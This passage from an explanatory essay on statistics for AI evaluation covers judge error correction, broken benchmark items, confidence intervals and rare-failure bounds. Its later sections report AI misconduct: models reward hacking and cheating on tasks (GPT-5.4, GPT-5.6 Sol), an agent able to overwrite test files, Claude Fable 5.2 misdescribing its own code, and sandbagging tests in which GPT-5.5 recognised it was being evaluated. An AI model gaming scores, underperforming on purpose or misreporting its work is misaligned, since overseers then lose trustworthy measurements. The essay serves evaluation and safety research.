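The estimated true rate is about 0.11%, or three to four disclosures in 3,000 conversations. The judge would have caught about three of them. The other 15 flags are false alarms, because the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the roughly 2,997 harmless conversations.

An uncorrected rate can also be too low. With this judge, that happens when the true rate is above about 4.8%, because missed disclosures then outnumber false alarms. Below that, the uncorrected rate is too high.

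The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by J because it measures how much of a real difference appears in the flagged rate. If J is 0.5, a real fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 5. If J is close to zero, the flags contain almost no information, and dividing by J magnifies every error.

### Why people should read every flag

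The corrected figure depends heavily on the specificity. At 0.996 instead of 0.995, the same 18 flags would imply a true rate of 0.22%, and at 0.994 they would imply no disclosures at all. The shop cannot know the specificity that precisely. Suppose that in its validation sample, the judge flagged 10 of 2,000 harmless conversations and caught 90 of 100 disclosures. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a 95% confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. For the shop, the interval runs from zero to about 0.6%, so the trial neither supports nor refutes the claim. An interval calculated as if the judge were perfect would run from about 0.4% to 0.9% and would exclude the best estimate of 0.11%.

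The shop can remove most of this uncertainty by having someone read the 18 flagged conversations, which might take an hour or two. If three contain real disclosures, the shop can discard the other 15 as false alarms and no longer needs to correct for specificity. Reading the conversations also shows what the assistant disclosed, which a formula can't show. Which conversations the trial happened to include is a separate source of uncertainty.

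Reading the flagged conversations doesn't reveal the disclosures that the judge missed. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90, three confirmed disclosures imply about 3.3 real ones, so few are missed that a random check of 300 unflagged conversations would almost certainly find none. The shop therefore has to measure sensitivity with planted disclosures, which may be easier to spot than real ones. If the judge catches nine in ten planted disclosures but only half of the real ones, three confirmed disclosures imply six real ones, and the true rate is twice the shop's limit.

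For failures this rare, the judge is better for filtering conversations than for measuring the failure rate. Lee and colleagues compared using the same human effort to validate a judge or to label test answers directly. On a set of chatbot comparisons, direct labelling gave a more precise estimate than any of the seven judges they tried. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to have any chance of being more precise than direct labelling, and far more when failures are rare. The shop's judge falls well short of that, but it is still useful because it reduces 3,000 conversations to 18 that a person can read.

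Error rates measured on one system may also be wrong for another. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that the judge's behaviour depends only on whether an answer is right. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that on biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for two models can even reverse a comparison, making the worse model seem better with high apparent confidence. If the shop changes the model behind its assistant, it should validate the judge again.

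False alarms also accumulate when testers retry an attack until the judge flags a success. If the judge has a specificity of 0.995, an impostor who never obtains data has a 63% chance of at least one false success in 200 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with an attack that samples up to 10,000 outputs per request. That attack ranked first in one comparison, but last after a correction for false alarms.

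### Broken items

Even a perfect scorer gives a wrong result if the item is broken. OpenAI treats broken items as a standard risk, with examples such as wrong answer keys, missing files and unreliable tools. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, are wrong. In the shop's test, the answer key might list an address under only one customer when two live there. The scorer would then count a disclosure whenever the assistant gave the other customer their own address. Fifteen such mistakes in 3,000 conversations would distort the result as much as the judge's false alarms do.

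SWE-bench Verified, once a standard benchmark of software engineering, lost its value partly because some of its items were broken. For each item, a model receives a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 items from an older benchmark, and kept 500. Developers then reported scores on these items whenever they released a new model.

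By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the items were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items, 27.6% of the set, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found that 59.4% had serious faults:

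- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the problem report did not mention. One item requires a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra work. One report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to items that OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 items, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only 3 points above the best model's score.

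Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the report did not, and it recalled which software version had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three reproduced solutions or details of some items from memory. The narrow tests were therefore rewarding models for having seen the answers, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

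Tests that are too lenient pass wrong answers, so an audit of failed items cannot find them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified items sampled. Evaluators who repair only the items a model failed will push its score upwards, so they should also check a sample of passes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review supervised by researchers found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public items broken, while engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the items. Even by the lower estimate, they must have passed broken items that make up at least about 8% of the total. Broken items may also partly explain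 why extra tokens barely raised scores on this benchmark.

### Checks for tests of AI agents

Tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have more room for such faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second. Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of several faults, including some in CVE-Bench, an eleventh benchmark that they helped to repair.

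| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that returns empty replies scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, paid programming jobs | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
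| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | A command in the database log counts as an attack, even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, web browser tasks | Real websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The empty agent on τ-bench did better than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Anyone who had run it before publication would have found the fault in minutes. Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist, which includes these checks:

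- For text matching, accept equivalent wordings, notice words such as "not", and reject answers that list every possibility.
- For an automated judge, document its accuracy, its consistency and its agreement with people.
- For code, have people verify the tests, and measure how much of the program they exercise.
- For changes to a database or website, accept every valid end state, and check that the agent changed nothing else.
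- For the environment, clear it between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and avoid live websites.
- For every task, run an automatic solver to prove that a solution exists, and investigate odd patterns, such as an agent that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones.

The shop's test has the same weakness as τ-bench. An assistant that answered every customer with "I can't help with that" would get a perfect score because it would never disclose anything. The shop should therefore run such an assistant as a baseline, and report both the real assistant's disclosure rate and how many customers' questions it resolved.

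## How much uncertainty a result carries

Suppose a model answers 400 of a benchmark's 500 items correctly and scores 80%. If the scoring was right, the only uncertainty is in using that score to predict other answers, because the model might answer the same items differently on another run, and people will ask it questions that are not in the benchmark.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy, each with its own margin of error. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on a fixed set of items, averaged over the answers it might give. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the whole population of similar items. The best estimate of both may be 80%, but they are not equally uncertain. The model's inconsistency is the only source of uncertainty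 about benchmark accuracy, while the estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which items happened to be in the benchmark.

If a model always gets the same 400 items right and the same 100 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because a different set of 500 items might have included 420 that it can answer, or 380.

According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators often publish one interval without specifying whether it describes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) or on similar questions (generalized accuracy). The usual interval is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ by more than chance would explain on a benchmark, even when the data can't show which would do better on similar questions.

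Safety claims nearly always concern generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on items similar to those tested. The shop wants to know about next month's conversations, and it drew its sample at random from a list of real ones, so it knows which population the sample represents. Most benchmark designers don't draw items at random, so the similar items are hypothetical and the interval depends on the assumption that they exist.

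### The standard error

The *standard error* measures how much a score would typically vary if testers repeated the evaluation with new items. For items marked right or wrong, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of items. For 80% on 500 items, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the interval takes four times as many items, because n is under a square root.

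Much current practice goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which brought such formulas from other sciences to a field that mostly published scores without them. Miller, who works at Anthropic, splits the uncertainty into a part that comes from the choice of items and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers. If the model answers each item K times and testers average the results, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

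(variance between items + variance between answers/K) / n

Collecting more answers per item reduces only the variance that comes from a model answering the same item differently each time. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items, going from one answer per item to two cuts the total variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds. Testers also can't treat four answers to each of 500 items as 2,000 independent results.

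Miller warns against making results steadier by lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. If a model gets one true-or-false item right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, a temperature of zero would make it always right on the first and always wrong on the second. The answers to each item stop varying, but the variance between items grows, tripling in Miller's example. Lowering the temperature also means that testers measure the model with different settings from those people use.

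### Items that succeed or fail together

The standard error formula assumes that each item is a separate piece of evidence. Often it isn't. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups:

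SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of items from the same group. When items in a group tend to be right together or wrong together, most of the products in the sum are positive and the error grows.

On DROP, a reading test, accounting for clustering raised the standard error for Anthropic's models from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the test's 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. Clustering almost doubled the error on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Testers can't guess the correction from the benchmark's design and have to calculate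 it from the item-level scores.

### Comparing two models on the same items

When the shop compared two models in the same plain setup, model A resolved 70 of 100 test complaints and model B resolved 60. If the models had faced different complaints, the standard error of A's 10-point lead would be √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), or 6.7 points. The 95% interval for the lead would run from −3 to 23 points, so B might be the better model.

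But both models faced the same complaints, and some were hard for both. A *paired comparison* removes this shared difficulty by using only the difference on each item. Suppose both models resolved the same 55 complaints, A alone resolved another 15, B alone another 5, and neither resolved the other 25. The standard error of the difference is √((0.20 − 0.10²)/100), or 4.4 points, where 0.20 is the share of complaints on which the models disagreed. The interval now runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points, and the shop has reasonable evidence that A is better in this setup.

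Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever both models took the same test, since they gain precision without extra testing. In an invented example, a model called Dreadnought beats another called Galleon on two of three benchmarks. Once the analysis accounts for pairing and clustering, only Galleon's lead on the third is larger than chance would readily explain. Testers need item-level results to make paired comparisons, which is a good reason to publish those results.

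The same arithmetic, run backwards, shows how large a test has to be. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Suppose two models disagree on 20% of items, and the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the usual 5% level of significance. The number of items is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/δ²

where d is the share of items on which the models disagree, δ is the difference to detect, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. This gives 7.85 × 0.20/0.03², or about 1,740 items. With only 500 items, the shop could reliably detect nothing smaller than 5.6 points.

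Miller calculates that detecting the same 3-point difference takes fewer questions, 969, if scores don't vary between repeated answers to the same question, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Collecting several answers per question can help when a benchmark is smaller. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

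A test with low power is especially misleading when it is used to show that nothing has changed. If the shop updates its model, tests 100 complaints and finds "no significant difference", the new version might still be 10 points worse. To support that claim, the shop would have to decide how large a decline it could tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that limit.

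### Small samples

Both the standard error and its 1.96 multiplier rely on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Safety tests often have too few items for this approximation to hold, because experts have to write each one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the most obvious problem. If a model fails all 20 items, p is zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the interval implies that the model is certain to fail every similar item.

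Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the ordinary 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with smaller tests. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative in which testers resample their data thousands of times, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

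They recommend the *Wilson interval* or a Bayesian one. Wilson's method finds every true rate compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. For zero successes in 20 attempts, it gives 0 to 16%. The Bayesian method starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on the data. After s successes and f failures, the result is a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution over the possible rates, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

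The choice of interval can decide whether a result refutes a claim. In the shop's final elicitation run, its automated impostor obtained personal data in 5 of 100 held-out scenarios, while the claim was fewer than 1 in 100. The ordinary interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%. It includes 1%, so it would leave the claim undecided. The Wilson interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, and the Bayesian one is almost the same. Both are entirely above 1%, so the shop was right to treat the claim as refuted.

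For groups of related items, only a Bayesian method that modelled the grouping was accurate at every sample size in the simulations. This comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian methods, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same kind of model that the methods assume. When they tried data that didn't match the assumptions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the ordinary ones. With thousands of independent items, all these methods give nearly the same answer, so Bowyer and colleagues disagree little with Miller about large benchmarks.

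### Separating ability from difficulty

Keller and colleagues recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, or GLMMs, which other sciences have long used. A GLMM estimates an AI model's ability and the difficulty of the items together. A simple version, which is the earlier formula for multiple-choice items without the allowance for guessing, is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b

where p is the chance that the AI model answers a certain item correctly, a is its overall ability, and b is how easy that item is. If a is 1.5, the AI model has an 82% chance on a typical item, 92% on an item with b = 1, and 62% on one with b = −1. The word "mixed" means that a is a fixed number to estimate, while the values of b are random draws from a bell curve. Once evaluators know how wide that curve is, they can calculate the average accuracy over items they have never tested, which is generalized accuracy.

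Keller and colleagues applied generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimates were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, such as that item difficulty follows a bell curve. Evaluators can check these assumptions to some extent, and items that fit the statistical model badly may turn out to be faulty. The estimated difficulties were also only weakly related to the difficulty labels GPQA's question writers gave, so a developer who picked "hard" items by label might not get items that are hard for AI models.

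A GLMM can also show whether a score reflects steady or erratic performance. A group of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, word problems about tables of penguins and problems about whether arguments are logically valid. Success varied more from question to question on the penguin problems, but the models were less likely than on the logic problems to get the same question right once and wrong the next time.

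### Average success and consistent success

Inconsistency matters to the shop because many customers ask for the same thing. If the assistant handles a refund request correctly 90% of the time, the chance that it handles eight in a row correctly is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark, introduced a measure of this called *pass^k*, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. The older *pass@k* is the chance that at least one succeeds. To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contain no failure:

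pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k), averaged over tasks

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If the assistant succeeds in 4 of 5 runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so pass^2 is 60%.

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Pass^8 would have been just 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success. It was higher because GPT-4o could do some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. Likewise, the 43% for the shop is correct only if every refund request has the same 90% chance of success. If the assistant always handles nine of ten equally common kinds of request correctly and always fails on the other, the average and pass^8 are both 90%.

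Researchers at Princeton University point out that this second pattern is easier to manage, because the shop can send the tenth kind of request to a person. When failures are scattered at random, the shop has no particular kind of request to redirect.

Even the latest models give inconsistent results when they repeat a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task from τ-bench and from GAIA, a test of general assistants. It scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while a model that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs scores 0.36. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, partly because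 busy servers change the order of calculations, which changes the rounding. Many models also did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. The study covers only two benchmarks with one harness for each, so other setups could give different results.

Refusals vary between runs too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) had one small Llama model answer each harmful prompt 20 times. A single answer matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts, and three answers raised this to 95%, so the paper recommends at least three answers per prompt. But a majority verdict can hide infrequent harmful answers. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 10% of the time counts as safe, yet an attacker who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one.

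Running every task dozens of times is expensive. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reduces the number of runs needed by using a statistical model of how success rates are spread across tasks. With five runs per task, its estimates closely followed results from 80 runs. Because the method pools information across tasks, it is better for estimating a system's overall reliability than for finding a single task that fails 1 time in 50.

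### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the shop replays n conversations and finds no disclosures. If the true rate of disclosure is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

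p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical *rule of three*, the shop needs about 3,000 conversations without a disclosure to support its claim of fewer than 1 disclosure in 1,000. A hundred such conversations would show only that the rate is probably below 3%.

The rule is well established in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and reports that drug regulators require it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. The shop's automated judge can also miss disclosures, and if it misses a tenth of them, the bound rises by about a ninth.

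If the test does find failures, the shop needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

| Disclosures found | 95% upper bound | Conversations needed to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,760 |

This is why the shop's rule allows one disclosure in 6,000 conversations but not two. A test of 3,000 conversations would cost less, but a single disclosure would fail the assistant. An assistant with a true disclosure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would fail the smaller test 26% of the time and the larger one 12%.

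Testers need proportionally more prompts to rule out a lower harm rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that if its prompts are roughly independent. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 prompts.

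Tests that find no failures are also poor at showing whether a model has improved. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes comparing a model before and after further training, where 2,000 runs of each version typically produce no failures. Both failure rates are then probably below 0.15%, but one could still be a hundred times the other. In this example, much longer testing showed that the training had made failures rarer. The paper proposes pushing the model's word choices in the opposite direction to the training until failures are common enough to count, then estimating the normal rates from those failures. This takes much less computation than running the model until it fails, but it requires access to the model's inner workings, and the estimate depends on failures increasing predictably as the push gets stronger.

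### Why 3,000 paraphrases are not 3,000 tests

The shop might try to reach 3,000 conversations cheaply by writing 300 scenarios and having a language model phrase each in ten ways. But if the assistant handles one version of a scenario safely, it will probably handle the others safely too. For groups of equal size, the effective number of independent tests is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 3,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 545. If all 3,000 conversations were clean, the upper bound would be 3/545, or about 0.55%. That is more than five times the shop's limit.

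If a test produces no failures, the shop can't estimate the correlation from it. The shop could use an estimate from a similar test that did produce failures, such as its impostor attacks. The cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count only the 300 scenarios, which gives a bound of 1%. Paraphrases are still useful for finding wordings that cause failures, but the shop needs more scenarios to lower the bound.

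### An advertised error rate of 1 in 100,000

Hospitals use AI to summarise patients' records, and an invented detail in a summary (a *hallucination*) could lead to the wrong treatment. Stanford (2026) reported no severe harm in feedback on 100 such summaries. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with severe harm in up to about 3% of summaries.

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, made a far stronger claim about its own product. It announced a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023) and later advertised a rate of less than 1 in 100,000. If these rates are per summary, supporting the first would require checking about 3,000 summaries and finding no severe hallucinations, and supporting the second would require about 300,000. At five minutes per summary, the larger check would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work for one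 person.

In September 2024, Texas announced a settlement with Pieces. According to the Texas Attorney General (2024), an investigation found that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on the products.

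Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement imposed no financial penalty, and no court ruled on the figures. The attorney general's announcement includes neither a corrected error rate nor the number of summaries checked, so the case does not establish how accurate the product was.

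Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, which is ample material for such a claim. But a summary counts towards the 300,000 only if someone checked it against the patient's record closely enough to notice a severe error. If Pieces had relied on doctors' complaints, for example, it would have missed every error that nobody reported. Even if the advertised limit held, 5.4 million summaries could contain up to 54 severe hallucinations.

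### Testing until something passes

The shop's 95% confidence applies to a single planned test. An assistant whose true disclosure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a disclosure. If the shop keeps drawing new samples and stops at the first clean one, the chance of a pass within ten tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. That chance is the same if the shop makes small changes to the assistant between tests that don't affect disclosures, though the retesting then looks like engineering work.

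When the assistant hasn't changed, the shop should pool all the results. Ten tests at this rate would produce about 30 disclosures in 30,000 conversations, which is clearly not a clean record. If the shop expects to test several new versions, it can divide the 5% among them in advance. With five planned tests, each gets 1%, and a clean test needs about 4,600 conversations instead of 3,000.

A similar problem arises when testers measure many things at once. Suppose a new version of the assistant is no different from the old one. If the shop compares them on 20 independent measures at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. It could then advertise that measure and omit the other 19. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) is more careful. It adjusted its main comparisons with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected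 share of false alarms among the differences that testers declare real, and labelled its other analyses exploratory.

Such corrections need care in safety testing because they require stronger evidence for every finding, including a finding of harm. A developer that tests for 20 dangers and corrects for all 20 tests could dismiss a real warning as noise. The shop should use a correction when it claims an improvement, but follow up any sign of a new kind of disclosure.

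Outsiders can't make any of these adjustments unless they know how many tests a developer ran and how large they were. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results in AI developers' reports and found that they were counts of different things. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times, and Google's Gemini report described between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the task. The audit covered one selected result per developer, so it can't show how common such reporting is. Some zeros also came without a denominator or a rounding rule. If a disclosure rate is rounded to the nearest whole percent, "0%" could mean 14 disclosures in 3,000 conversations.

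## When the model's behaviour distorts the score

Error bars assume that a model's answers reflect the property under test. Its answers don't reflect that property if the model has memorised the correct ones, refuses the task, takes a shortcut, or behaves differently because it recognises a test. Adding more test items of the same kind doesn't help, because the same distortion usually affects those too.

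### Contamination

Contamination raises capability scores. A model may have seen the test items in training, which is how some models could recite SWE-bench Verified solutions, or an agent may find the answers online during the test. Contamination can also inflate a safety score, because a model trained on published attack prompts may refuse those prompts but still comply with new ones.

Canary strings are markers in test files that let developers filter those files out of their training data. They also help with detection, because a model that can complete a long random marker from its opening characters has almost certainly trained on text containing it. But the filter misses forum posts that discuss a test item without copying the marker, and it works only if developers use it.

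Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 items, and the testers find the answers to 100 of them on public websites. The model got 95 of those right, but only 305 of the other 400, or 76%. To check whether the published items are simply easier, the testers run an older model, trained before the answers appeared. It scores 70% on the published items and 66% on the rest, so difficulty explains about 4 points of the new model's 19-point gap, and contamination probably explains most of the other 15. The testers should report 76% as the main result.

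New or private items are a stronger protection. OpenAI wrote several alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, only after training had finished, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of attacks came from an attacking model that the company had not used to generate training data.

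In July, the US government's NIST (2026) launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which tests models on "blind" data that their developers cannot see. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST scores every model the same way and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks over four phases.

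PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the initial tests use models that interpret images and cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. These tests are little help yet with claims about dangerous capabilities or safeguards, and NIST warns against assuming that early results predict performance in other uses. Private data also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't check it for broken items and it stays private only if nobody keeps the test traffic. METR therefore tests openly available models on its private tasks only through hosting companies that can run the models without retaining data.

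### Refusals

Refusals lower capability scores. Suppose a model is given 100 cyber tasks, solves 40, fails 25 and refuses 35. Its score is 40%, but its ability could be from 40% to 75%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could have solved. Dropping the refusals gives 40 out of 65, or 62%. That figure assumes the refused tasks were no harder than the others, which is doubtful because models tend to refuse the most dangerous ones. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected. The better remedy is to rerun the refused tasks on a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

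Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 show how large the effect can be. They are the same trained network with different levels of safeguards, and Anthropic listed both in one benchmark table. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Safeguards against cyber misuse caused the loss, even though the affected tasks had nothing to do with cyber-attacks.

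These safeguards can pass a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, so testers have to record which model answered as well as count refusals. This also matters for safeguard tests. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 was against the fallback model.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking raises scores, and the correction depends on a judgement about what counts as cheating. Suppose the shop's scoring software counts a complaint as resolved once the assistant closes the case. The assistant closes 80 of 100 cases, but reviewers flag 20 of those as closed without solving the customer's problem. If the shop counts the 20 as successes, the score is 80%. If it counts them as failures, the score is 60%. If it discards them, the score is 60 out of the remaining 80, or 75%. Reviewers may also disagree about which cases to flag. If the assistant gave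 8 of the 20 customers a voucher instead of tracing their parcels, one reviewer might call that a solution and another might call it cheating.

The 60% figure is right for a claim about what customers receive. It may be too low for a claim about what the assistant *can* do, because the assistant might have solved some of the 20 cases properly if the shortcut had not been available. To find out, the shop would have to fix the scoring and run those cases again.

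METR faced this problem when it measured GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. OpenAI reports that the first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR looks for such cases with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review each flagged run before changing its score.

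The judgement mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. In METR's usual harness, it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
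| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The spread is wide partly because few tasks are long enough to be informative at this level, and discarding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of them. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know that METR put more trust in other evidence.

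METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the same model might cheat less under a different evaluator's instructions. Reviewers can miss a hack if they rely on the model's account of its work, so they have to check what it did as well. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming through runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated judge had marked as cheating. The judge seemed wrong until a closer look showed that Fable had misdescribed its own code.

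### Sandbagging and the GPT-5.5 test

A sandbagging model lowers its score on purpose, for example because a high score might lead its developer to restrict it. Testers cannot tell sandbagging from a lack of ability by the score alone, but they can look for it by giving a model the same questions with and without a reason to do badly.

Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It created a situation in which the model understood that high scores might block its release or lead to "unlearning", meaning training that removes an ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly in two versions of the test and scored 99.6% on another sandbagging task. But in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to underperform, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that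 it recognised a test of its alignment (roughly, of whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0% of the samples without that reason.

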